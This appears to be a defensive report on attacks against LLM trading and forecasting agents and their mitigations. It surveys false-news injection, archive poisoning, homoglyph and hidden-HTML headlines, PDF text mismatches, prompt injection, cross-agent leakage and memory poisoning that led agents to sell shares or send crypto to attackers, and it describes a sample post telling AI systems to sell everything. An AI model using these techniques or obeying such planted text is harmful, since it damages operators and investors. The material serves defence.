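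Testing an agent on a famous hoax can understate how far false news would move its trades. When the AP tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and in most of the others it mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", it sold in 96%. Gemini had apparently recognised the event from its training data, and such recognition would not help against a new false report.

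### False news that adapts over two months

Attackers can also plant false news day after day and learn from the agent's reactions. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automated this against an agent that traded Bitcoin over 60 days in March and April 2023 and kept a memory of earlier news and decisions. The attack program took real articles and changed small details, such as a number, a cause or the direction of a trend. If a detector flagged an altered article, the program rewrote it. It kept only versions that stayed close to the original.

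After each round, the program favoured the kinds of edit that had changed the agent's decisions. False articles made up 69% of what the agent retrieved, and its decisions differed from those in the clean run on 16 of the 60 days (26.67%). Three more general methods of writing misleading text changed between 9 and 13 decisions.

The attack used more access than someone who can only publish would have. It also altered the agent's prompt to encourage biases such as overconfidence or fear of losses, and it received the agent's results as feedback. The number of days on which it succeeded fell to 14 without the prompt changes and to 13 without the feedback. Liu and colleagues did not test the attack with both removed, which would be the closest match to a stranger posting online.

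Adding a summary of recent price patterns to the agent's context reduced the number of changed decisions from 16 to 11. The summary is meant to let the agent compare a story with recent market behavior. The test covered only one asset over one two-month period, and a difference of five decisions is small for an agent whose earlier trades and memories affect its later ones.

The changed decisions did not consistently reduce the agent's returns. The agent gained 23.50% on genuine news and 22.27% under AutoRedTrader, but it gained more under each of the three weaker attacks than on genuine news. Bitcoin's price moved enough in those two months for a few lucky trades to outweigh the effect of an attack.

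### Articles planted in a forecaster's news archive

In all the experiments with stocks, the planted text went straight into the model's context. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, tested whether it could also reach the model through a search step. They attacked forecasting programs that estimate the probability of a future event by searching an archive of 17.4 million news articles, rating the results for relevance and summarising the best ones. The programs used small open models and answered 500 real forecasting questions.

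The attacker used a language model to write articles that supported one answer and then placed them in the archive. The test counted only forecasts that began on the side of the 50% line that the attacker did not want. One article moved 56% of these forecasts across the line, five moved 74% and ten moved 89%. In one case, five articles raised the estimated chance that Tether, a cryptocurrency issuer, would be insolvent in 2025 from 15% to 95%.

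These raw rates overstate the effect of the false content. Running the same forecaster twice moved 12% of forecasts across the line, and five balanced articles on the same subject moved 30% of the eligible forecasts upward. Subtracting that 30% leaves an effect of 44 percentage points for five false articles. This comparison with neutral text, which the stock benchmark lacks, shows that extra text alone can have a considerable effect.

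The search and relevance steps did little to stop the attack. The search found 84% of the planted articles, and the model rated their relevance at 5.8 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.4 for genuine articles. Lu and Zhang also built a more cautious forecaster, instructed to distrust speculative and single-source reports, that kept fewer articles. It made better forecasts on clean news but was slightly more vulnerable to the attack. Its stricter filter removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the planted ones, so false reports made up more of what remained.

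The average forecast rose by about 21 percentage points regardless of the claimed publisher, whether it was a major news agency, an obscure site or one of the archive's most common outlets. This may be partly because the program reduces each article to bullet points before making a forecast, which can remove the publisher's name. An operator whose agent reads summaries should check whether they keep source names.

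This is compatible with the arrest report result, where the report stopped working once Wang and Saxena deleted its source, "federal investigators", from the claim itself. Lu and Zhang changed only the label on an article that could still quote officials and analysts, and a model can respond to an authority mentioned in a story while ignoring who published it.

### Steering by choosing what the agent reads

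An agent can also be misled by items that are each ordinary. *Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Rana Muhammad Usman, first version May 2026) reported that the choice and order of posts in a feed could change what an agent did next. The study covered 2,785 decisions by four open models. In the clearest cases, a one-sided feed raised the share of answers that agreed with it from 5% to 100%. The effect appeared when a model was uncertain, but not when it already had a firm preference.

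The October revision of *Counterfactual Evidence Audits Predict LLM-Agent Susceptibility to Ranked Context* (Usman, 2026) tested the choice of items shown to a model separately from their order. The items were short invented opinions, and the decisions concerned remote work, such as whether a company should require staff to come to the office. Choosing one-sided items changed a susceptible model's decisions, but rearranging the same items did not.

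Susceptibility varied greatly among seven families of open models. In three versions of OpenAI's Codex agent, 45 one-sided documents had no statistically significant effect on any of the six decisions, although Usman does not take this as proof that the agents are robust. Warning the open models that the selection might be biased had almost no effect on average.

This leaves open the possibility that someone could steer a trading agent without publishing anything false. A group could flood an investor forum with accurate but favourable posts about a stock, or a platform's ranking could happen to favour one side. Checking each post for truth would not catch either. The remote-work results don't show how strongly a trading agent would respond, particularly when it can also consult prices.

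The study offers a small test that an operator could adapt. Usman gave each model five documents supporting one side, then five mirrored documents supporting the other, and measured the difference in its decisions. In models not used to design the test, this difference predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 substantial effects that 45 documents later had. As a pass-or-fail check, the test missed four of the 13, so passing it is not enough to clear an agent.

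### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These percentages measure different things, so ranking them does not show that one agent is safer or one attack stronger than another. Even Wang and Saxena compare AutoRedTrader's 26.67% with their own two reports that worked on every stock.

| Experiment | Starting point | What the attacker added | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena, stock benchmark | No shares, about to buy or hold | One false item | Any change in action or quantity | 62% |
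| Wang and Saxena, newer models | 300 shares already owned | One false headline | A sale | 77% to 100% |
| Liu and colleagues | 60 days of Bitcoin trading with memory | False articles every day and changes to the agent's prompt | A different decision from the clean run | 27% |
| Lu and Zhang | A forecast on the side the attacker did not want | Five false articles | The forecast crosses 50% | 74% |

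In the stock benchmark, a false report of an SEC investigation changed 29% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, while a similar headline made each of the three newer models sell in at least 77% of cases. This gap doesn't show that the newer models are easier to fool, because the set-ups differed. The newer models owned shares they could sell and GPT-4o-mini did not, and the tests also used different wording and definitions of success.

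The rates also include different amounts of change that the false news didn't directly cause. GPT-4o-mini never changed its decision between clean runs, while Lu and Zhang's forecaster crossed the 50% line 12% of the time with no attack. In the Bitcoin experiment, an early trade can change the agent's holdings and memory, and therefore its later decisions, even on days when the false news had no direct effect.

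Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable, because the agent, the stocks and the scoring stay the same. Readers can reasonably conclude that false news moved this GPT-4o-mini agent more than those particular instructions did, or that changing the publisher's name did not affect those forecasters. To estimate how far false news would move a different agent's trades, the operator has to run that agent with its own prompt, typical holdings and usual feeds, and compare how it trades on false items and on neutral ones of the same length.

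## Removing hidden text and disguised characters

Cleaning text before the model reads it protects a trading agent against hidden-text manipulation. This takes fewer resources than any other defence because it needs only ordinary code, and it works with any model. *Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) measured how much such an attack could cost a simulated trading system.

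### How the system turned headlines into orders

The system started with $1 million and traded ten large US stocks over 14 months, from February 2024 to April 2025. A neural network forecast each stock's next price from 50 days of prices and volumes. A language model then matched each headline to one of the ten stocks, or marked it as unrecognised, before scoring its sentiment from −1 to 1.

The system averaged each stock's scores for the day, then averaged those daily figures over seven days to get s̄. It combined news and prices in one number:

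Σ = (w_p × Δ) + (w_n × s̄)

Here Δ is the forecast change in price, and the weights w_p and w_n add up to 1. The system bought when Σ was above a fixed threshold, sold short when it was below the negative of that threshold, and otherwise held cash. It gained 19.2% without an attack, compared with 7.9% for a version that used only the price forecasts.

### Two edits that readers cannot see

Look-alike characters break the matching step, because computers store a Cyrillic "a" and a Latin "a" as different numbers. On 1 August 2024, the model matched eight of nine original Nvidia headlines, but none after Rizvani and colleagues disguised the company's name.

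Hidden text distorts the scores given to headlines. The attack added a few words about losses and layoffs to each of nine headlines, inside HTML that keeps browsers from displaying the added words. The headlines' average score fell from 0.50 to −0.89, enough to lower the seven-day average by 0.2 for a week.

Rizvani and colleagues ran a separate trial for every stock on every day it had news, altering only that stock's headlines for that day. They used FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text. FinBERT failed to match 99.1% of the disguised headlines, but it also failed on about 10% of the originals. Hidden text reversed the sentiment of 65.6% of headlines. The average loss over the 14 months was 3.7 percentage points for look-alike characters and 3.2 for hidden text, or roughly $37,000 and $32,000. The system still made money, so its operator might never have noticed the attack.

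In the worst case for both attacks, altering Tesla headlines on 28 February 2024 lowered the return by 17.7 points. Headlines added only 11.3 points over the whole period, so one day of bad news data cannot directly explain the loss. The changed decision must have altered many later trades. Altering Nvidia's headlines a day later raised the return by 4.6 points. Every trial used the same clean run for comparison, and if that run was a lucky sequence of trades, almost any disturbance would tend to lower the return. The matching and sentiment failures are therefore stronger evidence than the losses.

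### Differences between ten models

Rizvani and colleagues also tried nine other models in place of FinBERT.

| Model | Original headlines matched | Disguised headlines matched | Sentiment reversed by hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97% | 88% | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 50% | 43% |
| o3 Pro | 95% | 46% | 86% |
| 4o | 95% | 36% | 45% |
| 4o-mini-high | 94% | 36% | 81% |
| 4o-mini | 89% | 14% | 46% |
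| FinGPT | 93% | 13% | 84% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 91% | 12% | 86% |
| FinLLaMA | 91% | 11% | 85% |
| FinBERT | 90% | 1% | 66% |

OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons before it answers, usually recognised the Cyrillic letters and read the name correctly. Look-alike characters changed the system's return by only 0.5 points on average. But hidden text still reversed 40% of o3's scores, and o3 Pro did much worse against both attacks, so an operator can't assume that a related model is equally resistant. The system also earned 2.4 points less with o3 than with FinBERT without an attack.

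The losses reported for the nine added models warrant some caution because, for each model, the share of days on which look-alike characters affected trading equals, to one decimal place, the drop in matched headlines. One day can have several headlines, so identical figures would be surprising if the two were measured separately.

These tests date from mid-2025. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that most popular models can now recognise many look-alike characters, but still fail on some that people can read easily.

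### Whether such headlines could reach an agent

An attacker has to alter the headline somewhere between the newsroom and the agent, for example as a rogue editor or by intercepting the connection. Rizvani and colleagues consider a compromise inside a large news vendor very unlikely. They also surveyed 27 finance practitioners, mostly from asset managers and hedge funds, and 24 said it was somewhat or very realistic that manipulated news could mislead an AI system into a bad trade. The question also covered ordinary false news, so the answers don't show how many worry about hidden text.

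Common software offers little protection by default. Rizvani and colleagues checked four popular libraries for extracting text from web pages, and none normalised Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Only newspaper3k removed some hidden HTML. The trading platforms QuantConnect and OpenBB filtered out neither attack. In the survey, 16 of the 27 practitioners said data providers prepare their news, so an operator who buys a feed should ask the vendor how it cleans the text.

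### A cleaning procedure

An operator can clean each web item in this order:

1. Render the page in a browser, as a person would see it, and keep the raw code as well.
2. Drop every element that the browser does not visibly show.
3. Turn coded characters into real ones, normalise the Unicode and remove zero-width characters, which *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) showed some models can decode as hidden instructions.
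4. Flag any word that mixes alphabets, such as Latin and Cyrillic.
5. Match the item to a company by an identifier in the feed's data, such as a ticker, and not by the name in the headline.
6. Compare the raw text with the text on the rendered page, and hold back items with unexplained differences.
7. Log what the code removed, with the original item, its source and the time of retrieval.

The second step has to cover more than the HTML setting that hides an element. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists tiny and transparent text, text in the background colour, text beyond the edge of the page and text behind an image. Genuine pages also hide menus and screen-reader labels, so hidden text alone is not evidence of an attack.

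Unicode normalisation does not undo the Cyrillic disguise. NFKC, the broadest of the four standard forms of normalisation, converts variants of a character, such as the full-width Latin letters in some East Asian text, to a common form. But a Cyrillic "a" is a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one, so it stays Cyrillic in all four forms.

The mixed-alphabet check catches a single Cyrillic letter in "Tarnbrook", but it can miss a word made entirely of look-alikes, such as Exxon Mobil's ticker, XOM, written in Cyrillic letters. The check can also flag legitimate text such as "µm", because NFKC turns the micro sign into a Greek letter.

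Some disguises use symbols rather than letters from another alphabet. Rizvani and colleagues give the example "Goog|e", with a vertical bar in place of the "l". Code that changed every bar to an "l" would fix this name but damage genuine headlines that contain bars. Rizvani and colleagues found one such headline in their data, which used a bar to separate "J.P. Morgan" from "Software".

It is safer to leave the headline unchanged and compare a temporary copy of each name. The Unicode Consortium publishes a table of about 6,565 look-alike characters, which is meant for detection rather than normalisation, according to paultendo in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. Code converts each copy into a "skeleton" by splitting accented characters into their parts, removing invisible characters and replacing each remaining look-alike with a standard equivalent. For example, "Goog|e"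 and "Google" have the same skeleton.

The skeleton should never replace the headline, because it also changes ordinary words. For instance, it turns "m" into "rn", so "Tambrook" and "Tarnbrook" match. This would expose an impostor using the similar spelling, but it would also flag a real company called Tambrook, so a match should prompt a check of the identifier.

Even with identifiers, the model has to work out what an article means for each company the feed links to it. When Rizvani and colleagues searched Refinitiv's news service for Microsoft, the results included a headline about a 13% jump in Nvidia's shares. The article also mentioned Microsoft, whose shares had fallen by 1%, so scoring the headline as Microsoft news would have given the wrong sign. Identifiers should also come from the feed's own records, since an attacker who controls a web page can put any ticker on it.

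Rizvani and colleagues built a simple cleaner that changes Cyrillic look-alikes back to Latin letters. It stopped every look-alike attack in their tests and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Its success was close to guaranteed because it reversed the same substitutions the attack had made. The researchers acknowledge that other characters would get past it, and they recommend combining cleaning with a model that can raise an alarm or block a trade when an item looks manipulated.

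### Comparing the raw text with the visible page

Comparing the text in a file with the text visible on the page can catch hiding methods that nobody has written a rule for. Murray's tool, PhantomLint, searches a document for passages that resemble instructions to a language model. It then makes an image of the area where each passage should appear and extracts the text from that image with optical character recognition (OCR). If words in the file are missing from the OCR result, the tool reports them as hidden.

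PhantomLint found the hidden instructions in all 26 test documents, which covered nine hiding methods, and in all 113 real documents that contained them. It raised false alarms on three of 3,257 conference papers, or about 0.09%. But Murray had found many of the real documents by searching for phrases like those on the tool's list, so the perfect score is less impressive.

The default settings would probably also miss the attack on the trading system. A hidden clause about layoffs is a false claim, not an instruction, so it may not trigger the OCR check. A trading operator would need to compare all the text that reaches the model, which would take longer and could produce more false alarms than Murray measured. PhantomLint already averaged 44 to 68 seconds per document on a 2021 laptop, which is acceptable for an annual report but too slow for breaking news.

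### PDFs and company filings

A PDF can display one text and give software another, even when it contains no hidden words. The file stores instructions for drawing each character separately from the information that programs use to extract text, so a font can draw an "R" that software extracts as an "A". Programs can also read columns in the wrong order, which could attach a figure in a financial table to the wrong label.

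Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, built test files for 25 such mismatches. Each of the 16 PDF programs they tested produced misleading text for at least nine mismatches. They then gave similar documents to seven commercial AI services. Each service gave a wrong summary or answer at least once for between 12 and 21 of the mismatches. None of the 1,260 control runs without a mismatch produced the attacker's content.

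Reading an image of every page was the strongest defence, but a service may not do this consistently. None of the 25 attacks worked on Google's Gemini 3 web chat with documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 worked, probably because the service had switched to extracting the text. Annual reports can easily be that long, so an operator should convert the pages to images in its own code or test the service on full-length reports.

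OCR is slow, so Liu and Ming also wrote a scanner that looks for suspicious structures inside the file. It took under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, versus more than 20 for rendering and OCR. Among 5,000 ordinary web PDFs, it flagged fewer than 0.5% for hidden text and a similar share for replaced text. Its font warnings were less useful. They appeared on 6.8% of academic papers, and all 30 that Liu and Ming checked by hand were harmless. An operator could scan every PDF and render only the flagged ones, but the scanner's rules target the 25 known mismatches and may miss new ones.

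For US filings, the agent can often avoid PDFs. Under the SEC's *EDGAR Filer Manual (Volume II)* (2025), companies file most documents as plain text, HTML or XML, and a PDF is usually only an unofficial copy. HTML filings still need cleaning. In *EDGAR HTML*, a help page for filing software, Turner tells users to write unusual characters as codes, so a Cyrillic letter can look like digits and punctuation until the cleaner decodes it.

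Genuine filings can also contain hidden facts if they use Inline XBRL, a format that adds machine-readable tags to financial reports. Novaworks' *How do I create a hidden fact?* advises companies to use hidden facts sparingly, but says they are sometimes the only option, such as when a report gives the same figure with different precision in two places. A filter that rejected every filing with hidden content would therefore block genuine reports. The operator's code can instead read the tagged figures as data and keep the hidden section out of the model's input text.

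### False claims in plain sight

Cleaning forces an attacker to write text that people can see, so editors and other readers can challenge it. But it does nothing against a false claim in ordinary words. For example, the invented post about Tarnbrook's plant would pass all seven steps unchanged.

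## Keeping instructions in the feed away from the agent's controls

Instructions in ordinary, visible words pass every cleaning step, so a defender should assume that some will reach a model. Input isolation limits what those instructions can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets a strict standard that once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects. A trading agent can't fully meet this standard, because its operator wants news to trigger orders. But the operator can decide in advance which orders news may trigger and which details of an order it may never affect.

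### Marking feed text as data

The simplest way to isolate feed text is to put it between markers and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. Some developers also repeat the operator's task after the untrusted text, or encode that text so it doesn't look like an instruction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that such methods give no hard guarantee.

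Marking feed text as data stops simple attacks. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) connected an agent built with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for crypto agents, to an X account and a wallet. A reply on X asking for a transfer made the agent send 0.001 ether to a stranger, and one trial used real money. The attack failed once they wrapped replies in data tags and told the model to distrust the contents. But it still worked if the owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, apparently because the stranger's request then resembled normal activity.

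Removing unneeded tools before the agent reads anything is a stronger measure. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Successful injections fell from 152 to 20. An attacker can still misuse the remaining tools, and a trading agent always needs the one that places orders.

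### A reader that can only fill in a form

In 2023 the software developer Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and a privileged model has the tools but never receives that text. The split achieves little if the quarantined model writes free-form summaries, because a summary can repeat a planted instruction. The quarantined model's answer therefore needs a fixed format, which software can enforce through constrained decoding, a method that limits the model to tokens that fit the format.

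Suppose a social post repeats the false story that inspectors have closed Tarnbrook's main plant. It also contains a sentence telling AI systems to sell everything in the account and send the proceeds elsewhere. The operator's code passes the post to a reader model that may return only this record:

| Field | Allowed values | Record for this post |
|---|---|---|
| Company | One of the 50 companies the agent follows | Tarnbrook Foods |
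| Event type | One of 12 listed types | Plant closure |
| Direction | Positive, negative or unclear | Negative |
| Source | The feed and account number | Social platform, account 48213 |
| Time | The time of publication | 08:42 |

The record has no field for selling other holdings or moving money, so the instruction never reaches the model that decides on trades. But the model still receives the false claim of a plant closure as a well-formed record, and its policy is to sell Tarnbrook on such news.

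Ordinary code should fill in the source and time from the feed's own data. If the reader filled them in, a post could cause it to name a news agency as the source. With code setting those two fields, the reader controls only the other three, which allow 50 × 12 × 3 = 1,800 combinations, or about 11 bits of information. Adding a free-text field such as "summary" would remove that limit and let the instruction through.

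The planted sentence can still influence the reader, for instance by making it report a takeover instead of a closure. The attacker gains little from this, since posting a false takeover story would have the same effect. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about software that screens job applications. A hidden instruction can improve the ranking of the résumé that contains it, but so can an invented qualification. The instruction can't lower another applicant's score if a separate copy of the reader handles each résumé. A trading agent should likewise process each post separately, so that a post about Tarnbrook can't change the record of a post about its competitor.

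The form also discards useful information. Wang and Saxena's agent responded less often to reports described as unconfirmed, but the form has no field for this, so the trading model would receive the same record for a cautious rumour and a firm report. An operator could add a yes-or-no field for whether the post presents the claim as confirmed, but a competent attacker would present it that way. Events that fit none of the 12 types would also be lost.

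### A planner that writes its plan before the news arrives

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it and the interpreter stores it in a variable.

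A simplified plan for the Tarnbrook agent might be:

```
post = get_latest_post("Tarnbrook")
record = reader(post, form)
if record.event == "plant closure" and record.direction == "negative":
    sell("Tarnbrook", 100)
```

The privileged model wrote these lines before any code fetched the post, so nothing in the post can add a line that buys another stock or moves money. But if the post falsely reports a closure, the last line will still run.

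In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe branch steering, in which an attacker uses planted content to trigger a step the agent's plan already allows. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, and showed that an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could send the agent to an attacker's website, because the plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices. A trading plan has the same weakness. If it allows the agent to sell in response to bad news, an attacker could trigger the sale by planting a false story.

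Planning in advance is harder when the agent could meet many situations. Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for CaMeL on AgentDojo, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models working without isolation. A trading agent that reacts to a short list of events should be easier to plan for than one that researches any topic it chooses.

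### Tracking untrusted data into the order

Even when an agent's plan is fixed, untrusted data can still fill in the details of an action. If the plan were to sell "the number of shares mentioned in the post", an attacker could choose the number. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling each piece of data with its origin and checking the labels before the agent acts.

FIDES, the design that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses the labels T for trusted and U for untrusted. Combining data gives the result the less trusted label, so T combined with U is U. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can then ask a quarantined model to extract something from it. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the label on the request itself, ℓ₀, and the labels on its n details. For a sensitive action,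 the strictest rule is:

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

The symbol ⊔ means "combine the labels", so a single untrusted ingredient blocks the action.

Applied to every field of an order, this rule would stop the agent from trading on news at all. FIDES can set a different rule for each field. An email's recipient must come from trusted data, for example, while the message may include text from the web. Nikolaou and colleagues give a rule for payments that blocks any transfer whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. An equivalent rule for orders would be:

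place order ⇒ not (account untrusted or quantity untrusted)

The operator could add the order type and limit price to the list. The company should come from the operator's watchlist. Then only the choice to buy, sell or hold has to depend on the news.

FIDES also labels data by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries less than a choice from a list, which carries less than free text. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer, because one bit is unlikely to carry a working injection. But one bit can determine whether an agent sells or holds, so a trading operator should not assume the risk is low just because the data carries little information.

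CaMeL checks its rules while the plan is running. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension also checks the whole plan before the first tool call. It converts the plan into a set of possible states and searches them for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it returns that path to the planner, which can then repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

The tracking itself can contain errors. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined CaMeL's interpreter and found that inserting an untrusted value into a string of text made the value count as trusted. A trading program could easily do this while assembling a prompt or an order note. Garby and colleagues built an alternative and proved its tracking rules correct in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

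### Security and lost usefulness

Several groups have tested isolation on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, which include paying bills and updating account details. These tasks are the benchmark's closest match to trading, although none involves trading on news.

| System | Model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 48 | 98.8% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | GPT-4o | 0 | 37.5% |
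| FIDES with label checks | GPT-4o | 0 | 52.5% |
| CaMeL without label checks | GPT-5.2 | 1 of 240 | 66.7% |
| CaMeL with label checks | GPT-5.2 | 0 of 231 | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues' agent with label checks | GPT-5.2 | 2 of 432 | 75.0% |

The GPT-4o results come from Costa and colleagues. The GPT-5.2 results come from Garby and colleagues, who reran CaMeL. The two groups used different prompts and policies, so comparing results within one group is safer than comparing them across groups. The samples are also small. Garby and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for CaMeL with checks extends almost 27 percentage points on either side of the estimate.

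Even so, label checks clearly make agents complete far fewer banking tasks. Many of these tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the checks exist to prevent. The right actions depended on what the agent read in about 44% of the banking tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks. The drop was much smaller on the office tasks, where FIDES completed 59% and the ordinary agent completed 75%. Trading on news resembles the banking tasks because the right action often depends on what the agent reads.

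Garby and colleagues' agent did better because its planner can "endorse" a piece of untrusted data, which marks it as acceptable for a sensitive action. An operator could endorse the reader's record in the same way. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES without constrained answers, so their results don't show how well a fixed form would work.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 112 multi-step professional tasks with five models and found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The average drop for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points.

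The strongest models also gain less from isolation in these tests. Without CaMeL, the planted instructions succeeded in 36.1% of trials on GPT-4.1, 1.5% on Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these attacks were fixed, and that in large-scale tests, adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model tested. Isolation is therefore most useful against wording that a model's training did not cover.

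### What the designers promise

The central guarantee is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as keeping an agent's execution within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select a branch of that plan but cannot create one. Costa and colleagues add that a planted instruction can still make the quarantined model return a wrong answer, such as an empty summary.

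These defences don't protect an agent that correctly reads a false statement and acts on it. Garby and colleagues' agent failed in two of 1,296 attacked runs across three models, both times on the same task. The user had asked it to read a text file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the contents with a malicious payment request. Garby and colleagues call such an attack "semantic in nature and out of scope for IFC-based defences" (IFC is information-flow control). CaMeL's threat model also excludes this case.

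In Wang and Saxena's main test, injected instructions changed only 14% of decisions, far fewer than false news did. Even perfect isolation would not stop false news, which is the larger problem. Isolation is more useful for an agent with many tools, such as one that can run programs.

### Text that passes between agents

Isolating each agent can fail to protect a system in which several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents that each ran CaMeL on GPT-5.2. A coordinator asked a database agent for information on job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the database did not affect the plans of the first two agents. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the data to an outside address.

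Trading designs that pass an analyst model's report to a trader model have a similar weak point. The fix is to send the instruction separately from the untrusted values and have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains tool output. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of trials without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent isolated and 0.0% with the separate channels. Every attack that succeeded despite individual isolation had passed from one agent to another in this way. The separate channels reduced task completion on the professional benchmark by only another 3.2 percentage points.

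### What altered instructions did to trading agents

An attacker who controls a trading agent's instructions can do far more than change one decision. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) gave agents $5,000 each and replayed a month of prices for about 100 Nasdaq stocks. They then reversed the directional cues in the agents' prompts but left the prices and trading software unchanged.

An agent that chose its own tools and steps went from 47 trades to 391. Its return fell from 7.81% to 0.89%, and at one point it had nearly all its money in one stock. An agent with a fixed sequence of analysis, decision and execution kept trading at about its usual rate, and its return fell from 0.91% to 0.57%. The fixed sequence may have helped, but this agent also had only about a fifth of its money invested, so less of it was at risk.

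This test assumes the attacker has access inside the system, since someone who can only publish a post cannot rewrite the operator's prompt. The results show what could happen if isolation failed completely, not how often a post would cause that failure. They also cover only one month and leave out the fees on 391 trades.

Yan and colleagues also tampered with the agents' records of their holdings. Inserting false trades into the saved position file cut the first agent's return to 1.88%. In another test, the software kept giving the fixed-sequence agent position data that included shares it had already sold. The agent kept selling, built up a large short position in a rising market and lost about 61% of its money. Before every decision, an agent should therefore get its holdings from the broker rather than from its own notes.

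### Planted text in memory

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that a false statement saved in an agent's memory returns in every later session that matches it. The stored text may also look like the agent's own experience, which could make the model less likely to reject it.

Patlan and colleagues demonstrated a memory attack on ElizaOS, which shared one memory across users and platforms. They sent a Discord message that contained a false record of earlier activity and ended with a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. When a user later requested a transfer on X, the agent sent the money to the attacker's address. The data tags that had stopped the simple attack on X did not help, because the instruction now came from memory.

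They then built a benchmark of crypto tasks and tested four models from 2024 and early 2025. On the most capable, Claude Sonnet 3.7, ordinary prompt injection almost never worked, while false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time. The test placed the false entries directly in the retrieved memory, so it doesn't measure how easily an attacker could get them stored. Extra training on attacked examples reduced attack success on a smaller model from 85.1% to 1.7%, though only on single-step tasks.

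Another method, MINJA, plants memories through ordinary queries. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that it stored its entries in more than 95% of attempts and achieved the attacker's goal in over 70%, under what later researchers called idealised conditions. The attacker must be able to query the agent, so a private trading agent is less exposed than a public bot.

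### Rules for what the agent may remember

Filtering an agent's memories by how trustworthy they sound is a weak defence. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confidently worded injection could earn a high trust score. It recommends scoring the content and the source separately and using the lower score, so that good writing can never raise an entry's score above its source's.

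The agent has to attach the source label when it first stores an item. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes three ways an entry's untrusted origin can be hidden: the agent summarises the entry, a trusted tool repeats it, or an attacker invents sources that agree with it. These attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences, but never against a design that permanently recorded each entry's origin when it was written and required independent confirmation before treating it as more trustworthy.

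Labels also need to stay attached to text when it is reworded. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, built a tool that looks for untrusted influence even after the original words are gone, including influence carried through memory into a later session. In 400 test scenarios, it detected such flows substantially better than a FIDES-style tracker. The tool works offline, so it can help an operator investigate a bad trade but won't block the order.

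A daily trading agent could start with these rules:

| Entry | Who may write it | Label | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings, cash and completed trades | Code, using the broker's records | Trusted | Replace before every decision |
| News events | The reader, using the fixed form | Untrusted, with the original source and time | One day for a rumour, a week for other reports |
| Past decisions | Code, using the order it sent | Trusted for the order, untrusted for the model's reasons | As long as the operator needs for review |
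| Lessons and summaries | The model, subject to a person's approval | The lowest trust level of anything the model had read | 30 days, or until the operator removes a source |
| Trading policy | The operator only | Trusted | Until the operator changes it |

The time limits are starting points, since none of these studies tested expiry dates on a trading agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) gradually lowers trust in entries as they age, and its software checks them when storing and retrieving them. An operator should also store the identifier of every source behind an entry, so that if a publisher retracts a story, code can delete the summaries and lessons that relied on it.

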